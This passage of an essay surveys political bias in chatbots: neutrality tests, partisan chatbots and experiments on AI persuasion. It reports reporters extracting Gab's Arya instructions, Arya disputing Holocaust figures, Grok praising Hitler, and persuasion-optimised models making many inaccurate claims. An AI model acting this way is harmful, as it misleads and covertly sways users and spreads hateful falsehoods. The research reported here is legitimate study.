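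OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were political, nearly a tenth of the political ones could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposite sides, such as asking for an argument for Democratic health policy and one for Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges whether the two answers match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model would score badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed 97% of the time, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama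 4 66%.

A model can score highly without showing each user both sides. It could get full marks by writing an equally good one-sided essay for each party's supporters, who would get what they asked for but not the other side's arguments. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its answers, and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

The obvious objection is that the companies are grading themselves, with their own models as graders. Anthropic still tests newer models for even-handedness, but it ran most evaluations of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, according to its *System Card* (2026) for those models. Stray and colleagues also criticize company tests for being opaque, reducing politics to liberal against conservative, and not using human raters. The criticism about opacity applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, which released its prompts and grading instructions so that others could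 rerun the test.

Anthropic checked its grader, Sonnet 4.5, against a competitor's model, GPT-5. The two agreed on 92% of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 also gave Gemini and Grok slightly higher scores than either Claude model, so crude favoritism seems unlikely. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that some disagreements arose because Claude gave more weight to whether the two answers were comparable in substance and presentation.

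Agreement between graders is still weak evidence that they are right. If two models learned from similar text and lean the same way, both may rate a slanted answer as balanced. The comparison with other companies' models was also uneven, because Claude ran with a system prompt telling it to behave in the ways the test rewards, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic found that these prompts can make an appreciable difference.

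### What American readers see

The political scientists Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer used human judges instead. They showed 10,007 Americans pairs of anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, and collected 180,126 judgments of how slanted the answers were. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

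Republican complaints alone would be weak evidence of a slant, because people with strong views tend to see even balanced coverage as biased against them. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. It can't explain why Democrats saw a slant toward their own side, so the agreement between the parties is stronger evidence.

Westwood and his coauthors also found that language models were poor at predicting whether people would see another model's answer as biased. This is a more serious problem for the company tests than favoritism, because a second AI grader wouldn't fix it.

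A simple instruction to be neutral made the model seem less slanted, especially to Republicans, and made people more interested in using it. The instruction seems to have worked by making the wording more ambivalent. Companies can add one at almost no cost, but ambivalent wording may not make an answer more complete, and survey respondents can't penalize a model for omitting facts they have never heard of.

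### A check in Sweden

A model that leans left in the United States may not lean left elsewhere. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models in Swedish before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals, mostly from online quizzes that match voters to parties, with 77 writing tasks such as speeches and LinkedIn posts. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labeled each text from −2 (argues only against the proposal) to +2 (argues only for it).

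A model's position on a proposal is the average of its labels. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts entirely in favor, 1 mostly in favor, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against. (It refused three times.) Its position was therefore

(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 ≈ −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok was also much more supportive of making health and school staff report undocumented migrants, scoring +1.22 against an average of −0.03. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects Grok's differences to Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views (quoted in Chalmers University of Technology, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*, 2026).

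All six models were closest to the center-left Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. The measure also codes every party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0, so a model that was neutral on everything would be closest to the party with the mildest positions. Being closest to the Social Democrats is therefore weak evidence of a lean toward them.

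In a similar American test, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Sweden is generally further left than the United States. If so, an answer on taxes that is centrist in Stockholm could be left-leaning in Texas, and an assistant with one default worldwide could not be in the center everywhere.

When the prompt didn't call a proposal good or bad, no model argued against any proposal in most of its texts on it. This held across left and right, for proposals that included taxing the rich more, cutting taxes and leaving the European Union. It may be partly because each request stated the proposal as something that should happen. ChatGPT's model did best at staying neutral, with mainly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, while Grok wrote mainly one-sided support on 50.

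The researchers have not finished checking Gemini's labels against human ones. They also sent each request without conversation history, so the study did not test whether answers change as a chatbot learns about its user.

### Maximum equal approval

In 2025, Stray proposed a test of neutrality that doesn't depend on where a country's political center is. He borrowed from Wikipedia, whose editors try to describe disputes so that all the main parties would agree their views are presented accurately. In their 2026 study, Stray and his colleagues turned this into a definition that researchers can test.

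For a question x and an answer y, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the approval of the two sides, from 0 to 1. The Pareto frontier P(x) contains every answer that cannot be improved for one side without making it worse for the other. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval:

y* = arg min |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, for y in P(x)

Researchers could also compare the ratio of the two scores or maximize the lower one. In theory all three methods choose the same answer, and in the study they gave nearly the same results.

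Take the death penalty. The study asked people whether they favored it for convicted murderers, which determined their side, and one of its prompts was "Do you agree or disagree with the death penalty?" Suppose people gave five answers these invented scores:

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Case for the penalty | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Case against it | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
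| Both cases, with more space for abolition | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Both cases at equal length | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

The refusal has the smallest gap, but it isn't on the frontier because both sides prefer the last answer to it. The answer that gives abolition more space is ruled out for the same reason. That leaves the two one-sided answers and the last one, which is the neutral answer because it has the smallest gap of the three. Without the frontier requirement, a model could count as perfectly neutral by giving answers that are equally useless to both sides.

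Defining the sides separately for each issue also matters. Suppose liberals and conservatives were each evenly divided on the death penalty, and an answer scored 0.8 with supporters and 0.4 with opponents. Liberals and conservatives would each give it an average of 0.6, so a test that compared only those two groups would find no slant.

### What people approved of

Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that depend mainly on values and took 200 prompts, ranging from neutral to strongly charged, from Reddit posts. For each prompt, they collected default answers from five models and had GPT-5.4 write one answer for each side and a balanced one, for a total of 1,600. Each of the 7,434 participants stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

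The scores below are averages over the 20 issues. A score of 0.5 means people neither agreed nor disagreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", and 0.75 means they agreed.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Most equally approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% of issues | 10% of issues |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
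| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

The last column gives the share of issues on which each kind of answer came closest to maximum equal approval. The balanced answer won on 12 of the 20 issues. Each issue had at least one kind of answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. This is better than Stray had feared in 2025, when he wrote that on a question as bitter as whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, perhaps only 20% of each side would approve of the best possible answer. (Gaza was not among the 20 issues.)

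Grok's default response shows why averages can mislead. Its average scores from the two sides were almost equal because its leans on individual issues largely canceled out. It leaned liberal on issues such as abortion and affirmative action and conservative on others, including deportation and transgender athletes, so someone who asks only about deportation gets a slanted answer. On 19 of the 20 issues, some other answer did better with one side and at least as well with the other.

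Replacing an answer from someone's own side with a balanced one lowered approval slightly on average, from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 among liberals, a drop of under 10% for each. But approval fell by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. The two sides' paragraphs were always the same length, and Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all.

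How much people mind a balanced answer depends on what researchers ask them. On average, agreement that the answer was fair fell by at most 2%. In 2025 Stray had proposed asking people whether an answer fairly represents their view among others, which is easier to agree with than "I approve". Some people may think an answer about abortion is fair and still not want it.

The balanced answers also had an advantage over the defaults. GPT-5.4 first wrote the full case for each side, then shortened both to equal length, while the default answers came from a bare request for about 150 words. The comparison is therefore better evidence about this way of writing answers than about which company's model is the most neutral. The method also resembles using opposed advocates, except that one model argued both sides and the user read both.

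Participants rated answers to questions that other people had asked, and didn't have to choose a chatbot. The study found that partisans can tolerate balanced answers, but it didn't test whether they would keep using a balanced assistant if another always agreed with them.

### The case for a source that both sides trust

Stray and colleagues base their case for equal approval on the purpose of neutrality. Drawing on research on conflict and mediation, they say that purpose is to keep people on both sides willing to rely on the same person or institution. They also use an argument from the philosopher John Rawls that people who didn't know which side of a dispute they would be on would want a rule that treated both sides alike.

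They also accept AI built for advocacy, so their argument supports a mixed arrangement. They call having several widely trusted models an essential public good, and those models could exist alongside any number of partisan chatbots.

The survey partly supports this case, because people who approved of an answer also tended to say they could trust the AI and would use it again. But they agreed less readily that they could trust the AI than that its answer was fair. One good answer probably doesn't earn much trust, especially from someone who already distrusts the company behind the AI.

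### False balance, the status quo and truth

Critics of balance say it gives bad arguments standing they don't deserve. After reading a balanced answer, one participant wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." Such complaints were rare. Participants gave very low ratings to 4% of balanced answers, and about a tenth of the comments on those complained of false balance, or 0.4% of all balanced answers. The rate was about the same for default responses, of which 7% got very low ratings and 6% of those drew the complaint.

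But all 20 issues were about values, where balance is easiest to defend. Stray and colleagues reply that most real controversies involve values, and that apparent disputes about facts are often disputes about which sources to believe. They would also leave out fringe views. One rule they suggest would guarantee a place in an answer with k sides to any cohesive group that makes up at least 1/k of the public, so an answer with four sides would include any such group with at least a quarter of the public.

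This rule excludes the belief that the earth is flat, but it would admit a false belief shared by a quarter of the public. Stray and colleagues accept this to some extent, with exceptions such as incitement to violence, because they think that excluding a large faction from democratic debate can turn it against democracy. OpenAI instead requires balance only between "legitimate" viewpoints, and Anthropic only where there is no consensus. This handles popular errors better, but the company then has to decide which views are legitimate.

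A related worry is that treating unequal sides equally preserves the status quo. Stray and colleagues reply that equal treatment helps small groups, that people dispute who has the power, and that favoring even the weaker side would drive the other away from the shared source. The last reply is good if shared trust is the main goal, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks the weaker side is owed more than an equal hearing. It also doesn't answer another version of the objection. If only views with many supporters count as sides, a reform that few people support so far is left out, as votes for women probably would have been by a model built this way in the 1840s.

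Finally, people can approve of an answer that is false. Stray and colleagues expect each side to catch answers that mislead in the other's favor. Supporters of the death penalty would mark down an answer that misled readers in favor of abolition, and opponents would mark down one that misled readers against it. They point to a study in which political motives helped crowdsourced fact-checking more than they hindered it.

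Checking for equal approval from both sides should work reasonably well for catching errors that hurt one side and that its members can recognize. It won't catch mistakes that both sides share or omissions that neither notices. The study didn't score the answers for accuracy, and Stray and colleagues leave the link between equal approval and truth to future work. A developer could check the facts first and use equal approval only to choose among the answers that pass.

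## Chatbots sold with a political viewpoint

Some developers offer a chatbot's politics as a reason to use it and make no attempt at equal approval. In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, David Rozado, a researcher who studies political bias in AI, showed how little it takes to build a partisan chatbot. He made RightWingGPT by training an existing language model further on conservative answers, a process called fine-tuning, and put the computing cost at under $300. According to Slashdot's *Researcher Builds RightWingGPT to Highlight Potential Bias in AI Systems*, RightWingGPT praised free-market capitalism, played down the effects of climate change, and repeated right-wing misinformation when pressed about conspiracy theories. Rozado let the *New York Times* question it but never released it to the public. He also made a left-wing counterpart in the same way.

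Others soon tried to turn the idea into a business. Charisma News' *New AI Chatbot Harnesses the Power of the Gipper* describes an early chatbot named after Ronald Reagan. Its maker promised that conservatives could use it without fear of being "canceled or shamed".

### Arya

Arya is the main chatbot of Gab, a far-right social network whose founder, Andrew Torba, calls himself a Christian nationalist. Gab says it built Arya "with Christian values and conservative principles". Torba has advertised it as the only model that consistently lands in the right-wing quadrant of the Political Compass, an online quiz.

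Gab has not explained how it trained Arya. In early 2024, reporters got the chatbot to print its instructions, which included orders to believe that the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated and that climate change is a scam. Models sometimes invent such instructions, but Arya's later behavior fits them. *Gab AI*, by Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, includes replies that disputed how many Jews died in the Holocaust. Most conservatives don't believe this, so "conservative principles" is a poor description of what users get.

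In July 2025 Gab let people on X, formerly Twitter, summon its chatbot Arya by tagging it in a post. Within weeks users had tagged Arya in more than 92,000 posts, and it had replied over 56,000 times. Many people who saw those replies had never visited Gab and may not have known who made the chatbot, so a declaration of its political viewpoint on Gab's own site doesn't help them.

### Truth Search

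Trump Media, which owns Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, launched an AI search tool called Truth Search in August 2025, using technology from the AI search company Perplexity. Trump Media's chief executive said the tool would make Truth Social "an even more vital element in the Patriot Economy", according to 404 Media's *Trump Is Launching an AI Search Engine Powered by Perplexity*.

Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) compared Truth Social's AI search tool with Perplexity's public website on seven questions, including what happened on January 6, 2021, and whether Trump lost the 2020 election. The answers were mostly similar, but the two sets of sources did not overlap. On Truth Social, Fox News was the most common source for every answer, and sometimes the only one. The public site cited Wikipedia, NPR and Politico, among others.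 Perplexity said its customers set their own restrictions on sources, so any restriction would have been Truth Social's choice. Truth Social's announcement did not mention one. CJR's *Going Nuclear* (2026) tested the Truth Social tool nine months later by asking for the latest news on the Iran war, and all ten sources were from Fox News.

Users can guess the politics of a search tool on Trump's own network but not which outlets it leaves out, so part of its slant is hidden.

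### Socialism AI and a planned Christian platform

The main left-wing counterpart is Socialism AI, which the World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist publication, launched in December 2025. The site's *Introducing Socialism AI* is unusually clear about the chatbot's viewpoint, promising answers "grounded in Marxist theory" that serve workers and "not the needs of capital". The chatbot draws on the site's archive of more than 100,000 articles. Lehman (2025), in *Will Lehman*, a promotional item on the same site, says it had "thousands of users" in its first week, but no independent count seems to exist.

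Religious versions are at an earlier stage. Huey Alert's *The First Christian AI Platform* promotes Testament, a planned platform for churches and believers, and seeks early investors.

### Grok

Grok is harder to classify. Elon Musk's company xAI presents it as truth-seeking and has not declared a political outlook for it, but Musk has steered it when he disliked its answers. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologized for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it. The next day, a new version gave low birth rates as the answer.

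That same month, xAI changed Grok's published instructions so it would not avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI temporarily took it offline. PolitiFact lists earlier problems, including a manipulation in February 2025 that kept Grok from naming Musk when users asked who spread misinformation. Torba called Grok's antisemitic posts "glorious" and used the episode to promote his own chatbot, according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *MechaHitler and the New Age of Digital Antisemitism*.

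### Seven chatbots take two quizzes

In autumn 2025, researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, checked whether such chatbots have the politics their makers advertise (*Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*). They gave seven chatbots the 62-question Political Compass and a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz. They asked each question three times, in separate chats, and used the most common answer.

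Arya's answers matched the way it was marketed. It was the most conservative of the seven chatbots on both economic and social questions, and Pew's quiz placed it in the group furthest to the right. When asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot gave both 50 or declined to rate them.

But Arya was also inconsistent, giving three answers that differed on 42.5% of the questions. Some differences may have been minor, such as "agree" instead of "strongly agree". Still, if Arya unexpectedly supports a tax on the rich, the user can't tell whether the answer reflects a good argument or would have been different a minute later.

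Truth Search came out left of center on both quizzes, even though every outlet it cited was conservative. Many of the citations had little to do with the question. When asked about public funding for broadcasters, it cited an article about Trump at the United Nations and another about the Chinese Communist Party. Trump Media seems to have changed the list of sources without changing the political leaning of the model that writes the answers.

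Grok had moved right on the Political Compass since an earlier test, but it came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz. So a single quiz can be a poor guide to a model's politics.

### The *Washington Post* test

The *Washington Post* got a very different result for Arya in June 2026. It asked six models 30 political questions and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports the share of answers in each category.

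| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The table gives a slightly higher ratio for one-sided answers, about 15 to 1. If answers with both kinds of argument count for both sides, the ratio is only about 2 to 1, because 97% of Arya's answers contained a left-leaning argument and 50% contained a right-leaning one.

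The test has serious problems. The *Post* told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level and without a title for "the essay". *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critique with a replication, found that these instructions caused much of the one-sidedness. GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any instructions. Claude's share fell from 38% with the full instructions to 17% without the word limit and 9% without any instructions.

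Some questions were also poor tests of ideology. One asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and the *Post* counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer, though most Republicans would say no. The critique therefore kept only questions on which at least 30% of each party favored the answer assigned to its side. On those questions, GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers 16% of the time and Claude never did. GPT-5.5 still leaned left more subtly, often presenting both sides and then favoring the liberal one.

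The replication did not include Arya. Its figures imply that 11 of the 30 questions failed the 30% rule. Arya gave 15 left-only answers, so at least four were on the other 19 questions, which were ordinary disputes between the parties. It gave at most one right-only answer on those 19. These numbers are tiny, but a word limit only explains why a model gives one side of an argument, and a conservative model with room for one side should usually have given the conservative one.

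Both tests of Arya may be right. In a quiz, the chatbot gives its own opinion, which Gab had an obvious reason to work on, while a short essay depends more on the arguments that the underlying model produces most readily. Gab could also have changed the model between the tests, or the *Post*'s instructions could have replaced Gab's. On some subjects, Arya's slant is also plain in ordinary answers. Myers and Thompson (2025) found in *Right-Wing Chatbots Turbocharge America's Political and Cultural Wars* that right-wing chatbots such as Arya played down violence by right-wing groups.

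### Why a conservative chatbot might lean left

The most likely cause is that these models learned from much the same text. A developer first trains a model to predict an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web, then fine-tunes it and gives it instructions. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its rivals, or even from their answers. Fine-tuning a model on abortion and immigration changes its answers on those and related subjects, but when asked about college curricula or labor unions, it may still repeat what it learned earlier. Instructions don't fully solve this either, because models don't always follow them, as Roose points out in *The chat-bot culture wars are here*.

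An experiment on Chinese propaganda shows that training text can strongly affect a model's political answers. Researchers trained a model on 64,000 examples of text scripted by the Chinese state and asked it whether China is an autocracy. Fortune (2026) reports that the original model said yes, while the retrained one described China as democratic. The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they compared those models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. GPT-4o's Chinese answer was more favorable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time, presumably without OpenAI intending it.

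This supports the idea that training text causes the leftward lean in American tests, but doesn't prove it. Developers also reward models for being agreeable and for deferring to scientific bodies, which can favor liberal positions on subjects such as climate change. The lean also appears outside the United States. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish test in which the most popular chatbots scored in the center or left of it.

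### Making a declaration reliable

A maker could start by publishing the chatbot's instructions. xAI had published Grok's, so outsiders could see what the company changed just before Grok's posts about Hitler. But instructions don't show what data a chatbot was trained on or how it was fine-tuned, and readers have to trust that the published version is the one in use.

Outside audits can check a chatbot's behavior directly. Maxim Lott's website, Tracking AI, gives chatbots the Political Compass test every day, often enough to catch an overnight change like Musk's. Arya's results suggest that auditors also need to ask ordinary questions, allow answers of normal length and repeat each question several times. They must also account for models that adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking. Brookings wants the industry to agree on a standard that third parties can test. Such checks may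 soon matter legally. The New Republic reports that the Federal Trade Commission has proposed treating "undisclosed ideological objectives" as possible consumer fraud.

The political nutrition label that Fisher and colleagues propose would put this information in one place. It would break a model's bias down by dimension and list possible sources of it, with separate labels for different countries and languages. Here is how much of one an outsider could fill in for Arya:

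| Item on the label | What is known about Arya |
|---|---|
| Economic views | Furthest right of seven chatbots in Brookings' quizzes |
| Social views | Furthest right of seven chatbots in Brookings' quizzes |
| For or against the establishment | Not measured by Brookings or the *Post* |
| Training data | Not published |
| Who built, rated and tested it | Not published |
| Other countries and languages | Not measured by Brookings or the *Post* |

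Only the maker can supply some of these entries, and it has little reason to supply embarrassing ones. Outsiders can fill in others, but their results depend on the test they use. A label based on the *Post*'s results would place Arya on the left. A fair label would therefore give several results, with their dates and the version tested, but few users would read one that long. Fisher and colleagues accept that disclosing a bias doesn't remove it or stop it from influencing people.

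### Who can afford to build one

Few of these makers could afford to train a leading model themselves. Trump Media had revenue of $3.7 million in 2025 and lost more than $700 million, and it bought its AI from Perplexity. *ProleWiki RAG MCP vs WSWS' (trots) Socialism AI*, by editors of a rival Marxist wiki, claims that Socialism AI is ChatGPT and DeepSeek with added instructions. If so, a chatbot built to oppose capitalist AI depends on it, but nobody seems to have confirmed the claim. Of the companies here that market a chatbot by its politics or its opposition to "woke" AI, only xAI trains leading models itself, and it needed the fortune of one of the world's richest people to do so.

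The products on offer also leave out most voters. They include chatbots for Christian nationalists, Trump supporters and Trotskyists, but none for ordinary center-right or center-left voters. The chatbots' audiences appear to be small. Truth Social as a whole, including its search tool, had 22.5 million visits in March 2026, while X, where Grok answers questions, had 4.4 billion.

The theorem on competing models requires at least one well-informed provider whose bias offsets the others'. Arya and Truth Search are poor candidates because Arya disputes the history of the Holocaust and Truth Search relies on a handful of outlets. Grok comes closest. In the *Post*'s test, it gave only right-leaning arguments a third of the time, far more often than any other model. On transgender rights it gave only the right-leaning side, the side Musk also takes. Grok therefore adds the most political variety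 to the market, although its maker has not declared a viewpoint.

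## Experiments on how slanted models change opinions

A slant in Grok or any other chatbot matters more if talking to the chatbot changes people's minds. Since 2023, researchers have tested this in experiments with more than 80,000 people, and on average opinions have nearly always moved toward the model's side. There is less evidence on whether knowing about the slant helps people, and some of it conflicts.

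### Influence without an attempt to persuade

In the first large experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue one side or the other. People with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the negative assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

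People's own opinions moved too. In a survey afterward, 45% of those who wrote with the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The two assistants shifted opinion by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations. These effects are small, but the task took only about six minutes. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% found the suggestions unbalanced when the assistant agreed with them, and 30% did when it disagreed. Because the control group had no assistant, the experiment can't show what effect a balanced assistant would have had.

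A model can also change people's opinions when nobody has told it to take a side. For *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) recruited 935 registered American voters while Joe Biden and Donald Trump were the presumptive nominees. Some 695 of them had five exchanges about the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo, and the other 240, the control group, wrote down their own thoughts. The models tended to favor Biden, even when talking to Trump supporters. Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after, and Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Compared with the control group, each model raised Biden's score by between 1.5 and 2.3 points.

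The paper reports that Biden's lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. That looks much larger than the 1.6-point gain in the average score, partly because the researchers counted anyone above 50 as a Biden voter, so a person who moved from 50 to 51 added a whole vote. The average score is a better guide to how much people changed their minds.

A stronger slant didn't always shift opinions more. Llama 3 favored Biden the most, but it raised his score among Trump supporters by only 0.8 points, while GPT-4, which favored him the least, raised it by 3.3. Some Trump supporters became more committed, including one who wrote that the conversation "makes me like Biden even less than before I started". Among undecided voters, however, Llama 3 added 7 points and GPT-4 had no significant effect. These groups were small, and Potter and colleagues can't tell whether slant caused the shift, since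 a fair account of two candidates' policies might also help one of them.

### Movement against one's own party

To isolate the effect of slant, researchers have to compare slanted models with a neutral one. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The versions differed only in their hidden instructions.

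In one task, participants played a mayor with leftover money to divide among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final decision. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. All four changes differed significantly from those made with the neutral chatbot.

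The slanted versions differed from the neutral one in what they emphasized, but they did not use noticeably different persuasion techniques. The conservative chatbot talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one talked about an equitable society. A user who saw only one of these conversations would have had little to compare it with.

The other task covered little-known subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. People again moved against their own party. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot became more favorable to the conservative topics, and Republicans who talked to the liberal one became less favorable to them. But on topics that liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot made members of both parties more favorable, and the liberal chatbot had no additional effect.

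That neutral chatbot had declined to take a position on 76% of the questions in the Political Compass quiz, but it evidently still changed people's opinions. About 81% of participants began by asking for a definition, and a plain description of an unfamiliar policy's aims may be enough to make the policy sound like a good idea.

### Why facts persuade, and what they cost in accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study, tested what makes a chatbot persuasive in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for a set position, and rated the statement again. Those who talked to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved 11.8 points further toward the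 model's position than people who had no such conversation. For Grok 3, the difference was 9.1 points.

GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message. In a follow-up survey a month later, 36% to 42% of its effect remained.

Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people worry AI will do to voters, helped very little. Giving the models information about the participant added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence helped more, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that simple instruction.

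Training for persuasion also worked, even with a small model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would change a person's mind most, and sent that one. This raised the effect of a small open-weight version of Llama from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A party or campaign therefore doesn't need a leading AI company's resources to build a persuasive chatbot. That makes influence less concentrated, but it also makes hidden partisan chatbots easier to produce.

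The most persuasive models were also less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive condition |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, everyone | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift among people who had disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
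| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about one inaccurate claim per conversation in the average condition and between six and seven in the most persuasive one.

The inaccurate claims seem to be a side effect of making so many factual claims. When the researchers told a Llama model to make information up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people any better. Makers of declared-viewpoint models may want them to persuade people, which could make them less accurate. But a maker could give a chatbot a conservative or progressive outlook without training it to persuade, and this study gives no reason to think such a chatbot would be unusually inaccurate.

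Slanted models can also change which candidate people prefer. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 United States presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They found larger effects on candidate preference than researchers usually find for video advertisements, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

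Scientific American reports that the effects were stronger among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles than among Americans. The largest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Voters may have had firmer opinions about Trump than about psychedelics, which would make their opinions about Trump harder for a chatbot to change.

In all three countries, models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told the models to be truthful. The cause is unclear but may be the text the models were trained on. If so, a conservative chatbot and a progressive one built on the same model could both be open about their politics and still differ in how accurately they inform their users.

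Most of these models are now old. A newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found that AI was more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had to type, which may have favored the AI, but people also type to chatbots.

### Whether a warning protects people

The case for declaring a viewpoint depends on people allowing for a slant when they know about it. Fisher and colleagues' experiment didn't test this, because they told nobody about the slant until the study was over. When asked after using a slanted version whether the chatbot had been biased, 54% of participants recognized that it was, but their opinions had moved about as much as those of participants who hadn't noticed.

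This is only weak evidence that awareness doesn't help. The comparison included fewer than 200 people, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers also didn't control who noticed the slant. If the people who noticed had heard the most blatant arguments, the comparison could hide a real protective effect.

People who said they knew more about AI than most changed their opinions less in some of the comparisons, most clearly among Democrats on conservative topics. Fisher and colleagues suggest that teaching people about AI may protect them better than changing the models would. This correlation is weak evidence for that, because knowing more about AI could go along with other traits, such as being harder to persuade.

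A better test is to assign warnings at random, as Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) did in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, using newer versions of the earlier writing assistant and 2,582 people. In their first experiment, suggestions from GPT-3.5 favored standardized tests in schools. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that participants' opinions moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions moved even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

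In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote with suggestions from GPT-4 about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers warned some of them about the bias in the suggestions before they wrote and told others immediately afterward. Neither message reduced the shift in opinions.

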